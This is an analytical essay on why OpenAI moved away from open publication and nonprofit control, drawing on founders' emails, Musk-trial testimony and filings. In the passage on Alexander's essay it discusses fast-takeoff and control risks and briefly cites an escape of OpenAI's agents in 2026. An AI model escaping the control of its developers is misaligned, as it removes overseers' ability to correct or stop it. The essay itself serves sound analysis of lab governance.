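Almost everyone who has given evidence stands to gain or lose something. Musk owns a competitor, and OpenAI (2025) told the court that he had "tried every tool available to harm" it. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted his control to pass to his children. Altman has a large stake in the fusion company Helion, one of several firms that both he and OpenAI have dealings with. Leike and Markov went to work for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for safety-minded researchers.

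People do not always take the side that benefits them financially. Markov told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Hilton, another of the twelve, had defended the company in 2022. Testimony against a speaker's own interest or earlier opinion deserves more weight than Musk's or Altman's.

The verdict in Musk's case does not help either side, because the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. In May 2026 it took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026), written by legal scholars with no obvious stake, concludes that "commercial interests prevailed" in 2023. That conclusion is about the outcome and leaves open what the people involved believed.

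### Five questions that separate the explanations

Proof that a lab needed money cannot decide between the commercial view and the learning view, because both expect it. The answers to these questions can:

1. Was the reason on record before the benefit arrived? If a lab gave a safety reason before it had anything to sell, it did not invent that reason to protect sales. It may still have left the reason unused until it became convenient.

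2. Do private papers match public ones? They should if the labs learned. If the leaders' convictions eroded, the two should match at first and diverge later, and if the mission was an instrument, they should differ from the start. Selection works on sincere and insincere leaders alike, so private papers can't test it.

3. What evidence changed minds? If a lab names a lesson, the people who were there should recognise the story. Brundage rejected OpenAI's account of GPT-2, writing that "none of" the caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI had not shown its new standards to be better than the old ones.

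4. Did changes ever cost the lab anything? Some should have, if safety lessons drove them. On the commercial view, a lab accepts a large cost mainly when its rivals must bear it too, or when a scandal or a government leaves it little choice.

5. Do labs with other owners change in the same way? Google DeepMind has a rich parent, and Zuckerberg and Musk control their own companies. If outside investors wore down OpenAI's promises, these labs should have kept theirs for longer. If they all changed alike, that would fit selection, but it would also fit learning, since they all work with the same technology. Timing would then be the better guide, because a lab that learns should change course when the evidence appears, and a lab under commercial pressure should do so when its position in the market shifts.

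## Openness: which came first, the safety reason or the commercial one?

By January 2016, more than four years before OpenAI sold access to a model, its founders had written down a safety reason for becoming less open. This rules out the simplest commercial explanation, that the company discovered the dangers of openness only once it had a product to protect. But the founders also wrote that staying open in the meantime would help with recruitment.

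The dates only make sense if we separate three kinds of openness. Other researchers can learn from a paper how a lab got its result. If they have the code, they don't have to rebuild the method, though they still have to pay for the training. If they have the weights, they have the finished model. OpenAI stopped releasing these at different times. In 2020 it withheld GPT-3's weights but published a detailed paper on how it had built the model. In 2023 it withheld GPT-4's weights and also left the method out of its report.

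### What the founders told each other

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk a plan for the board to approve any release that might endanger humanity. He wanted to refer to the rule in both the bylaws and the researchers' employment contracts. Musk objected to other parts of the email in his reply but did not address this plan. OpenAI published Altman's email in December 2024.

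The rule at least named who would decide and required a decision before release. OpenAI probably did not adopt it in that form. The bylaws it filed with California in August 2017 have articles on membership, committees, officers and grants, but no heading about releasing technology. They do give the board general control over the nonprofit's activities, so the board could presumably have blocked a release anyway.

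Altman sounded quite different in public. When the journalist Steven Levy asked him at the launch whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" (quoted in Slate Star Codex). He may have thought the exception too remote to mention, but anyone who read the interview would have concluded that OpenAI meant to give away even superhuman AI.

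The first serious challenge to OpenAI's openness came from DeepMind, the rival it had been founded to counterbalance. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk. He linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*. Copies released in 2024 hid the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reprints a version from Musk's lawsuit that includes it. Hassabis had an interest in the matter, but it is hard to say whether that interest favored openness. OpenAI was hiring from the same small pool of researchers as DeepMind, but a lab that keeps its own work private also gains from a rival that publishes.

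Alexander's essay is best known for its race between a careful developer and a careless one, but he also questioned whether the danger that openness was supposed to prevent was bad enough to justify the risk. If one company dominated the market for AI, as Microsoft had with Windows, competitors and regulators could deal with it. If someone used AI to build up power against the state, the government would probably step in while it was still stronger. Neither remedy works if an AI becomes stronger than the American military before anyone can respond. But that requires a very fast takeoff, which is when giving everyone the research is most dangerous. On this argument, openness protects people mainly against the milder dangers.

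Alexander thought a fast takeoff was plausible, by analogy with evolution. He estimated that it took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. AI might likewise cross the range of human ability quickly once it reached the level of an animal. In that case, a careful lab would have to do most of its safety testing on the animal-level system, and if it had published that system, someone else could scale it up before the testing was done.

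So far AI has improved through a series of models that rivals have often matched within months. This is closer to the gradual progress under which Alexander thought OpenAI's plan made sense. His worry about control has proved better founded, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 shows.

Musk forwarded Hassabis's email to his co-founders within six minutes, and Sutskever answered in under an hour. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument about a hard takeoff fairly, did not dispute it, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that, for the time being and perhaps somewhat longer, sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" because it helped OpenAI recruit. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes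 later.

In this exchange, the founders cited safety as a reason to close off their research and competition as their reason to keep it open, nearly the reverse of what they had told the public the month before. Altman had also argued privately, in June 2015, that distributing AI widely would make it safer, so it would be unfair to call openness only a recruiting tactic. But Sutskever, who directed the research, described publication as a way to hire people, and Musk agreed.

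OpenAI badly needed help with recruiting. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that new recruits were getting $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 annual bonus, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. A researcher who joined OpenAI might give up a lot of money, and the freedom to publish helped make up for it.

By March 2016 Brockman had drafted OpenAI's answer to a Wired fact-checker. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the draft, which matched the founders' private view about future secrecy but did not mention recruitment.

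### Whom publication helps

Bostrom's paper, which was circulating by the spring of 2016, was the fullest early treatment of the case for selective secrecy. In May, O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) quoted its main finding, that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race just as advanced AI arrives.

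A leading lab that is a year ahead and needs six months to make its system safe can take that time and still finish first. If it has been publishing its code and methods, its closest rival may be only two months behind and would overtake it during those six months. Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, so a lab that accepted his analysis could reasonably publish freely at first and stop later. OpenAI therefore had a respectable reason for early openness besides the one Sutskever gave, which was recruitment.

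In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community, and wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked the narrower question of whether publishing a research result helps people who would misuse it more than people who would defend against them. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps the defenders, because the software's maker can fix it and send the fix to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this would carry over to AI, since many misuses exploit people and institutions, which are much harder to fix. They thought the answer depended on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well attackers could use it, how much effort would go into a defence,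 whether a good defence existed, and how easily it would spread.

These two arguments apply to different kinds of openness. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning gives some support to withholding GPT-3's weights, because most people who wanted to produce propaganda in 2020 could not have trained the model themselves, and no software update protects readers from fluent lies. It gives much less support to hiding how large a model is, since a well-funded rival may learn something from that number but a fraudster can't use it. To justify that secrecy on safety grounds, a lab has to rely on Bostrom's argument about races, but a company that cared only about profit would also want to avoid helping its rivals.

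### The charter of 2018

OpenAI made its expectation of secrecy official in its April 2018 charter. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. This resembles Bostrom's distinction between the kinds of openness that help and the kinds that make a race between developers closer.

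The clause is the best public evidence for the learning view, because OpenAI wrote it when it had no investors and no product. But it sets no threshold, so almost any later act of secrecy could count as fulfilling it. The founders had also been discussing a for-profit since the previous summer, and they raised some of their security worries in that discussion. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and proposed combining AI research with a for-profit hardware business starting in 2018.

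OpenAI's description of itself changed at around the same time. It still listed open sharing among its aims on the form it filed with California in August 2017, but not in the 2018 tax return that Willison (2026) examined in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. OpenAI can't have completed that return until 2019, the year it created the capped-profit company, so it may have dropped the wording before or after the new structure and its investors were in place.

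### GPT-3: an open paper and closed weights

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2 on safety grounds, but it had published them all by November. It never published the weights of GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper, released in May 2020, gave the model's size, design and mix of training data, and OpenAI began selling access to the model in June.

OpenAI's announcement gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organisations besides big companies could have run them. And OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. The announcement listed the commercial reason first, but the order doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

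The safety reason did affect how OpenAI ran the service. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) describes a private beta for selected developers and states that OpenAI reviewed every app before it went live. Reviewing apps one at a time slows sales, so this is a small example of the costly caution that is otherwise hard to find before 2025. It is a weak example, because young companies often limit a new service while they work out how to run it.

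The return also lists Jukebox, which generates music, and Image GPT, which completes pictures. OpenAI published the weights of both but withheld those of the model it was selling. That fits the commercial explanation, but it also fits the safety one, because people could do more harm with convincing text than with rudimentary singing.

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft. Having only one licensee limits the risk from a dangerous model, but having none would have been safer, so OpenAI must have had another reason for the deal. Nine days after the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", in another message that Internal Tech Emails published. The message shows that Altman was thinking about competition with DeepMind that autumn. It doesn't reveal a hidden motive, because OpenAI said openly that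 it needed money.

### The missing open-source line

OpenAI later removed the line about open-sourcing its technology from its founding certificate, but sources disagree on when. *Not for Private Gain* cites amended articles filed on 23 April 2020 and quotes a new purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". KTVU's *Live updates* from the Musk trial dates the removal to 2022, in a summary of the May 2026 closing argument by OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy.

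April 2020 seems the more likely date for the change. The open letter cites a filed document, whereas a reporter in court was paraphrasing a speech. OpenAI would also naturally have dropped the old line when it rewrote the purpose around AGI. It may have amended the certificate more than once, or the change may only have become widely known later.

The date matters because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 seven weeks after 23 April 2020. If it removed the aim of open-sourcing its technology from its certificate on that date, it did so while it was presumably preparing its first commercial product. If it removed the aim in 2022, it was updating the certificate to match what it had been doing for two years. In either case, OpenAI had already taken on investors.

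According to KTVU, OpenAI's stated reason in court was that it did not want to speed up its competitors' progress. Alexander and Bostrom would recognise this as a safety reason, but it is also a commercial reason for any company with trade secrets. Knowing which competitors OpenAI had in mind would help separate the two motives, because a lab worried about safety should mind helping careless rivals much more than careful ones, while a lab worried about its market should mind most about helping its closest rival.

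The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, called the amendment an illegal diversion of charitable assets. The petitioners accepted that there was "reason for concern about open source AI" but said that a desire for profit had driven the change. They also argued that OpenAI could not use money donated under the old purpose, or products built with that money, for the new one. That argument would hold even if OpenAI had changed the certificate purely for safety, so it doesn't show why OpenAI made the change.

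At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI's founding charter had required it to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. "Required" is too strong, because the charter only promised to "seek to" do so "when applicable". Eddy replied that if Musk really believed AGI needed a nonprofit, open-source lab, he would have set up xAI as one. That is a fair point about Musk, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's own reasons.

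### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave the model's test scores and a long account of its risks, but left out its size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models together as its reasons. It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

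Sutskever separated the two reasons that same week in an interview with James Vincent of The Verge. He said that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was not yet as salient a reason for secrecy as competition, he said, though he expected that to change. He also said "we were wrong" about OpenAI's earlier openness. He argued that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful, and he thought this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

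Sutskever's ranking deserves a lot of weight because he was chief scientist, he was explaining a decision his own lab had just made, and putting safety first would have been more flattering. His ranking and the emails make it fairly clear that the safety reason for secrecy came first, by 2016 at the latest, but that the competitive reason was stronger when OpenAI stopped publishing its methods in 2023.

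### Can both defences be true?

Sutskever's statement "We were wrong" implies that OpenAI once believed in openness and then changed its mind. In a March 2024 post replying to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI defended itself differently. It said Musk had understood that "the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and it quoted Sutskever's January 2016 email as proof. The main text cut the quotation off just before the clause about recruitment, although the full email appeared further down. Sutskever was one of the post's five named authors, so he had made both defences.

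Sutskever's 2016 and 2023 statements are hard to reconcile. If he already thought in 2016 that OpenAI should stop sharing its science as AGI approached, he did not need to learn this by 2023. He may have meant in 2023 that OpenAI had misjudged the timing and stayed open too long. But he had said in 2016 that the openness would be temporary, so ending it as planned would hardly be a change of mind.

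The best way to reconcile the two defences is to separate OpenAI's mission, which was to spread the benefits of AI, from its policy of publishing research to do that. A lab can keep its mission and decide that a policy was mistaken. This is coherent and probably what OpenAI would say, but it doesn't fit Altman's 2023 statement that OpenAI had originally thought it should release everything. His own proposal for board consent shows that he was planning for exceptions before the lab opened.

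The founders may also have disagreed. Altman could have meant what he told Levy about open-sourcing superhuman AI, while Sutskever never believed it. Or both may have expected OpenAI to become less open eventually, and let the public hear a simpler message because it attracted researchers. The emails are consistent with either possibility.

Both defences can be true if we read them narrowly. OpenAI never made a binding promise to open-source AGI, and it did change its policy on publishing research. But the broader claim that "open" never meant open source is false, because OpenAI used those words in its certificate, as did Altman at the launch. Musk's "Yup" weakens his own complaint, but it doesn't affect what OpenAI owed to researchers and donors who had only heard the public version.

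### Open weights again in 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman had signalled the change in January, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model. He told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and that not everyone at the company agreed. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had predicted that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise.

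OpenAI's stated reasons were that developers wanted models they could run and adapt on their own machines, and that smaller organisations and people in poorer countries might not be able to afford the alternatives. OpenAI also said it wanted the world to build on models made in the United States.

OpenAI made a separate case that the release was safe enough. Its staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by training it further on biology and hacking tasks, since a malicious user could do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports that even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of risk in both areas. The retrained model was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than the open models already available.

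This is a better safety argument than any OpenAI gave for closing GPT-3 or GPT-4, because it rests on an experiment that could have come out the other way. It also answers one of Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, since people who wanted to misuse an open model could already get others nearly as good. But that was true only because DeepSeek, Meta and others had released their models. Competition had made open weights more attractive to OpenAI and also lowered the extra risk of releasing them.

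The experiment helps explain why OpenAI thought the release acceptable, but not why it wanted to release anything. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without releasing its weights. Either caution or the wish to make money from selling the model would lead a lab to keep its most capable model closed.

### What would settle the order

The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal papers from the first half of 2020. They should show when it decided to withhold GPT-3's weights, and whether it had already decided to sell access. If staff had concluded that the weights were too dangerous to publish before anyone proposed a product, the safety reason came first in fact as well as in OpenAI's public account. The board's minutes on the amended certificate would also help if they record why OpenAI dropped the open-source line, as would any advice OpenAI received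 from the outside parties it mentioned in the GPT-4 report.

Outsiders could also test the charter using only public information. In 2018, OpenAI expected to share less about capabilities and thought it would become more important to share its work on safety, policy and standards. Rivals could use much of that work without learning how to build a stronger model, so a lab that published less for safety's sake had little reason to withhold it. Outsiders could check OpenAI's publications year by year, adjusting for staff growth, to see whether it shared more safety research as it shared less about its models. If both declined together, commercial secrecy would be the more natural explanation.

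## Nonprofit status to 2019: could donations have paid for the research?

Musk's early doubts about OpenAI's structure concerned incentives and urgency, not whether a nonprofit would run out of money. On 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he told Altman that an ordinary company beside a nonprofit would probably be better. He was objecting to the plan to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator stock, which "muddies the alignment of incentives". A year later he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people at OpenAI felt less urgency. That email is among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The founders began to treat money as the main problem only in mid-2017, for a technical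 reason.

### Why single large experiments mattered

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought that ideas came from top people, and that large computing clusters were worth having but less important. If he was right, a charity that hired well could compete with Google.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. In an update to Musk that OpenAI later published, he wrote that labs used computers either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until shortly before then, researchers could not spread one experiment across many machines. University labs could keep up with Google because its clusters let it run more experiments but not larger ones. Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of chips to run an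 experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

In OpenAI's own work on the video game Dota 2, each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for the one-against-one version with very small neural networks. Sutskever expected the full game, played by teams of five, to need experiments at least ten times larger.

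On 12 July he also argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they wait longer. The available hardware, he reasoned, therefore limits how large a model anyone will try. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then to spend exponentially more each year. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000. He had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

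This is the best-documented case of OpenAI learning something before it changed course. Sutskever named the evidence in private, when nobody yet had shares to gain from. But he had learned about the cost of competing, not about safety, and a lab that did not insist on being first would not have needed the same budget. His list of what OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI" began with having the best AI results each year and ended with "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

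### The sums

The launch announcement cited $1 billion in pledges, a tenth of Sutskever's $10 billion hardware estimate, but the pledges were never the working budget. In February 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years and Altman $10 million, with $5 million a year from others. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. At that average rate, it would have needed about 375 years to collect $10 billion. Musk has claimed to have given about $100 million, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put the figure at about $38 million in her January 2026 order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

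OpenAI needed much less money for 2017 and 2018. Sutskever thought that 5,000 GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. OpenAI's revenue for 2017, mostly donations, was about $33 million. In November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and noted that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Altman testified that OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million from donors in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

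| Sum | Amount | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges announced in December 2015 | $1 billion | 10% |
| Brockman's upper estimate of the need for 2018 | $150 million | 1.5% |
| Donations received, 2016 to 2020 | $133.2 million | 1.3% |
| Donations raised in 2018 | just under $50 million | 0.5% |
| Musk's donations, 2016 to 2020 | about $38 million | 0.4% |
| 5,000 GPUs, bought and run for a year | $17 million to $18 million | 0.2% |

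So donations could pay for the research OpenAI was doing in 2017 and for at least a third of what it hoped to do in 2018, but they fell far short of paying for its plan to build AGI. That plan turned out to be more expensive than Sutskever thought. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI had raised about $175 billion in investment, though some of that pays for serving customers (Lopatto, 2026).

### The quarrel over control

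The day after Sutskever's July email, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best one-against-one Dota players. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step: "This is the triggering event." In September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation for that step.

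They could not agree on who would control it. In August Brockman and Sutskever told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that they needed an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Yet in September they proposed giving Musk 51.20% of the shares and themselves and Altman 11.01% each. Musk also wanted to be chief executive and to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected to control only a quarter of the votes once the board grew to 16.

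On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it should not create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator if he chose to. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return" in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pressed him about control because they thought their equity was good enough. Musk answered nine minutes later that they could leave or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He had already told Birchall in August to hold back his usual quarterly $5 million.

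The founders wrote the letter in private and criticised themselves in it, which makes it unusually good evidence of their motives. It supports the erosion account, since two of them said that money had dulled a safety concern within weeks of anyone's offering them shares. But they then broke with their largest donor over that concern, at some cost. (The cost was not all on one side, because refusing Musk also kept open the chance of a better deal for themselves.)

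In 2015 the argument against a for-profit had been that shareholders would be in a hurry. Brockman and Sutskever still knew this argument, and in the same letter they warned that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". They were objecting to a possible purchase of the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, not to selling shares in OpenAI itself.

### Two readings of Brockman's notes

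Brockman kept a file of private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained and called a diary. In one entry he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Reports disagree about the date. Local News Matters gives August 2017, and PC Gamer gives the same month for a document that contains other lines from the entry. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. September 2017 is the safest date because the judge used it, citing the exhibit itself and Brockman's deposition.

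She did not give the day, which matters because the founders began reassuring Musk about the nonprofit only after the talks collapsed on 20 September. In the same entry Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics", which suggests that Musk's offer was still open. If so, Brockman was thinking about his share of a company that Musk was helping to set up, and the line is no evidence of deceit. It does show that he was considering his own wealth while choosing a structure for OpenAI. An 11.01% stake would be worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, whereas nobody can own a stake in a nonprofit. Brockman testified that he had meant a sum that would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. By the time he testified, his stake, for which he had paid nothing, was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's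 *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman as writing, on 6 November 2017, that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". They presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide his plans.

In January 2026 OpenAI published a longer extract and a different explanation. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted. In the next lines of the note, Brockman concluded that they could honestly tell Musk instead that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and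 quitting third.

OpenAI has the better reading of that sentence. Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. But the longer text doesn't make another line from the same day look any better. In it, he predicted a nasty fight and wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as showing an intention to deceive, though at that stage she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour. No jury decided the point, because the Oakland jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

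Musk's side had also shortened a quotation to its own advantage. It claimed in a filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain essentially a "philanthropic endeavor". According to the full notes of the September 2017 call, he wanted to move from a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something".

Brockman privately cited the need for capital too, so OpenAI's public explanation had a real basis. But it was incomplete, because he also wanted Musk gone and wanted to become rich.

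### Tesla, a coin offering and Musk's exit

After the talks failed, Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with a budget that OpenAI says would have started at $1 billion. The staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk let the others try to raise donations but expected them to fail. According to Brockman's notes, he told them that when donors "see the $10B they're going to run to the hills" and complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash.

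In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, to raise the $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says Musk agreed to it mid-month. On 31 January he rejected the idea as a "massive loss of credibility" and wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening that he and Sutskever had found wealthy people with an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". He still wanted to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because he considered the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool.

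Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla the previous June, advised Musk that investors would put plenty of money into a for-profit but "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk called this exactly right. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent on its office until September 2020.

Altman testified that the loss of Musk's quarterly donations had left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs for a time. But by December 2018 Altman was telling Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He may have been counting money that investors had promised, because he had been circulating terms for a for-profit since August. Either way, OpenAI did not create its for-profit in March 2019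 to avoid closing down.

The 2018 fundraising also does not reliably show how much donors would have given. In March, a few weeks after Musk left, Altman sent Microsoft a plan for a commercial venture in AI training hardware. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

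### How OpenAI LP worked

OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, on 11 March 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the company because the nonprofit was the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared the profits. They agreed in writing that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and only directors without one could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

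The cap limited each investor's total return to a multiple of their investment agreed in advance, which was 100 for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the other $500 million went to the nonprofit. The venture investor Vinod Khosla put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so at a multiple of 100 he could have received up to $5 billion. In July 2019, Microsoft got a lower multiple, which entitled it to at most $20 billion on its $1 billion investment.

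OpenAI presented this structure as a way to protect its mission. It said it knew of no existing legal form that "strikes the right balance", and the new one let it raise billions of dollars while the nonprofit kept control. The cap was meant to address the founding worry that a few shareholders would own the wealth AGI created. If it succeeded, OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe shareholders.

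The cap did much less to discourage haste. Until investors have made 100 times their money, they have as much reason to want more profit as any other shareholder. The total cap was "north of $250 billion", according to FindLaw's copy of the order, and the nonprofit would receive none of the excess until the company reached it. That left the board to restrain the company if safety and profit conflicted. Three of its eight members ran OpenAI, and another was Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was one of the investors. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property into the company, so the nonprofit could now influence the research only through its control of the company.

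The August 2018 terms advised investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that OpenAI might never make a profit. Birchall read them for Musk and saw a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" whose investors would be very focused on returns. He was too dismissive, because few companies tell investors, as OpenAI did, that directors owe them no duty. But he was right that people who invest with a possible 100-fold return will probably care about returns.

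### Other ways to pay

Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019). Vanian noted that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion every year. At that rate, it would collect $10 billion in a little over two years. A large charity could therefore raise that much, but a research lab with a few dozen rich supporters probably could not. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other backers would not give billions away and wanted a financial return.

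One third-hand report, which gives no figure, suggests that OpenAI might have raised more money as a nonprofit. In September 2017, Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky, a leader of the effective altruism movement, was on OpenAI's board by 2019.

Sutskever's email compared AI to physics, which needs particle accelerators. Governments pay for those, so government money would have suited his reasoning. A government would not have needed a profit, though it might have been slow or have wanted military uses in return. Brockman's plan of July 2017 ended with a "government project", but he wrote "when: ??" beside it, which suggests that nobody had started on it.

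OpenAI could also have accepted a smaller role, which donors could have paid for. With about $50 million a year, it could have studied safety and policy and tested new ideas on modest models, leaving the largest ones to Google. But it would have given up on being a counterweight and lost much of the influence that its leaders wanted the money for.

A merger would have solved the money problem, but a merger with Tesla, at least, would have made control worse because OpenAI would have answered to Musk and to public shareholders. Joint projects were closer to the founding plan. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing over three years, and Microsoft supplied discounted computing that year in exchange for being named as a sponsor. Several companies might have done this on a larger scale without any of them owning the results, but only if they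 wanted a counterweight to Google enough to fund one they couldn't control.

To show that it could not have raised the capital any other way, OpenAI would need to produce the requests it made and the answers it got. The most useful evidence would be a proposal that asked major donors for $1 billion or more and guaranteed the nonprofit structure, along with their refusals. Letters to government agencies and Karnofsky's account of what he offered would also help. The first investors could settle part of the question by saying whether they would have donated the same money. Hoffman's foundation is the most interesting case because it was a charity that had already donated to OpenAI and could have done so again.

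## Nonprofit control after 2019: did the safeguards last?

When OpenAI took on investors in March 2019, it set up three safeguards. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, caps limited investors' returns, and the company's duty to its charter came before those returns. The board still has legal control, but the caps are gone, and the strict duty to put the mission first now applies only to safety and security.

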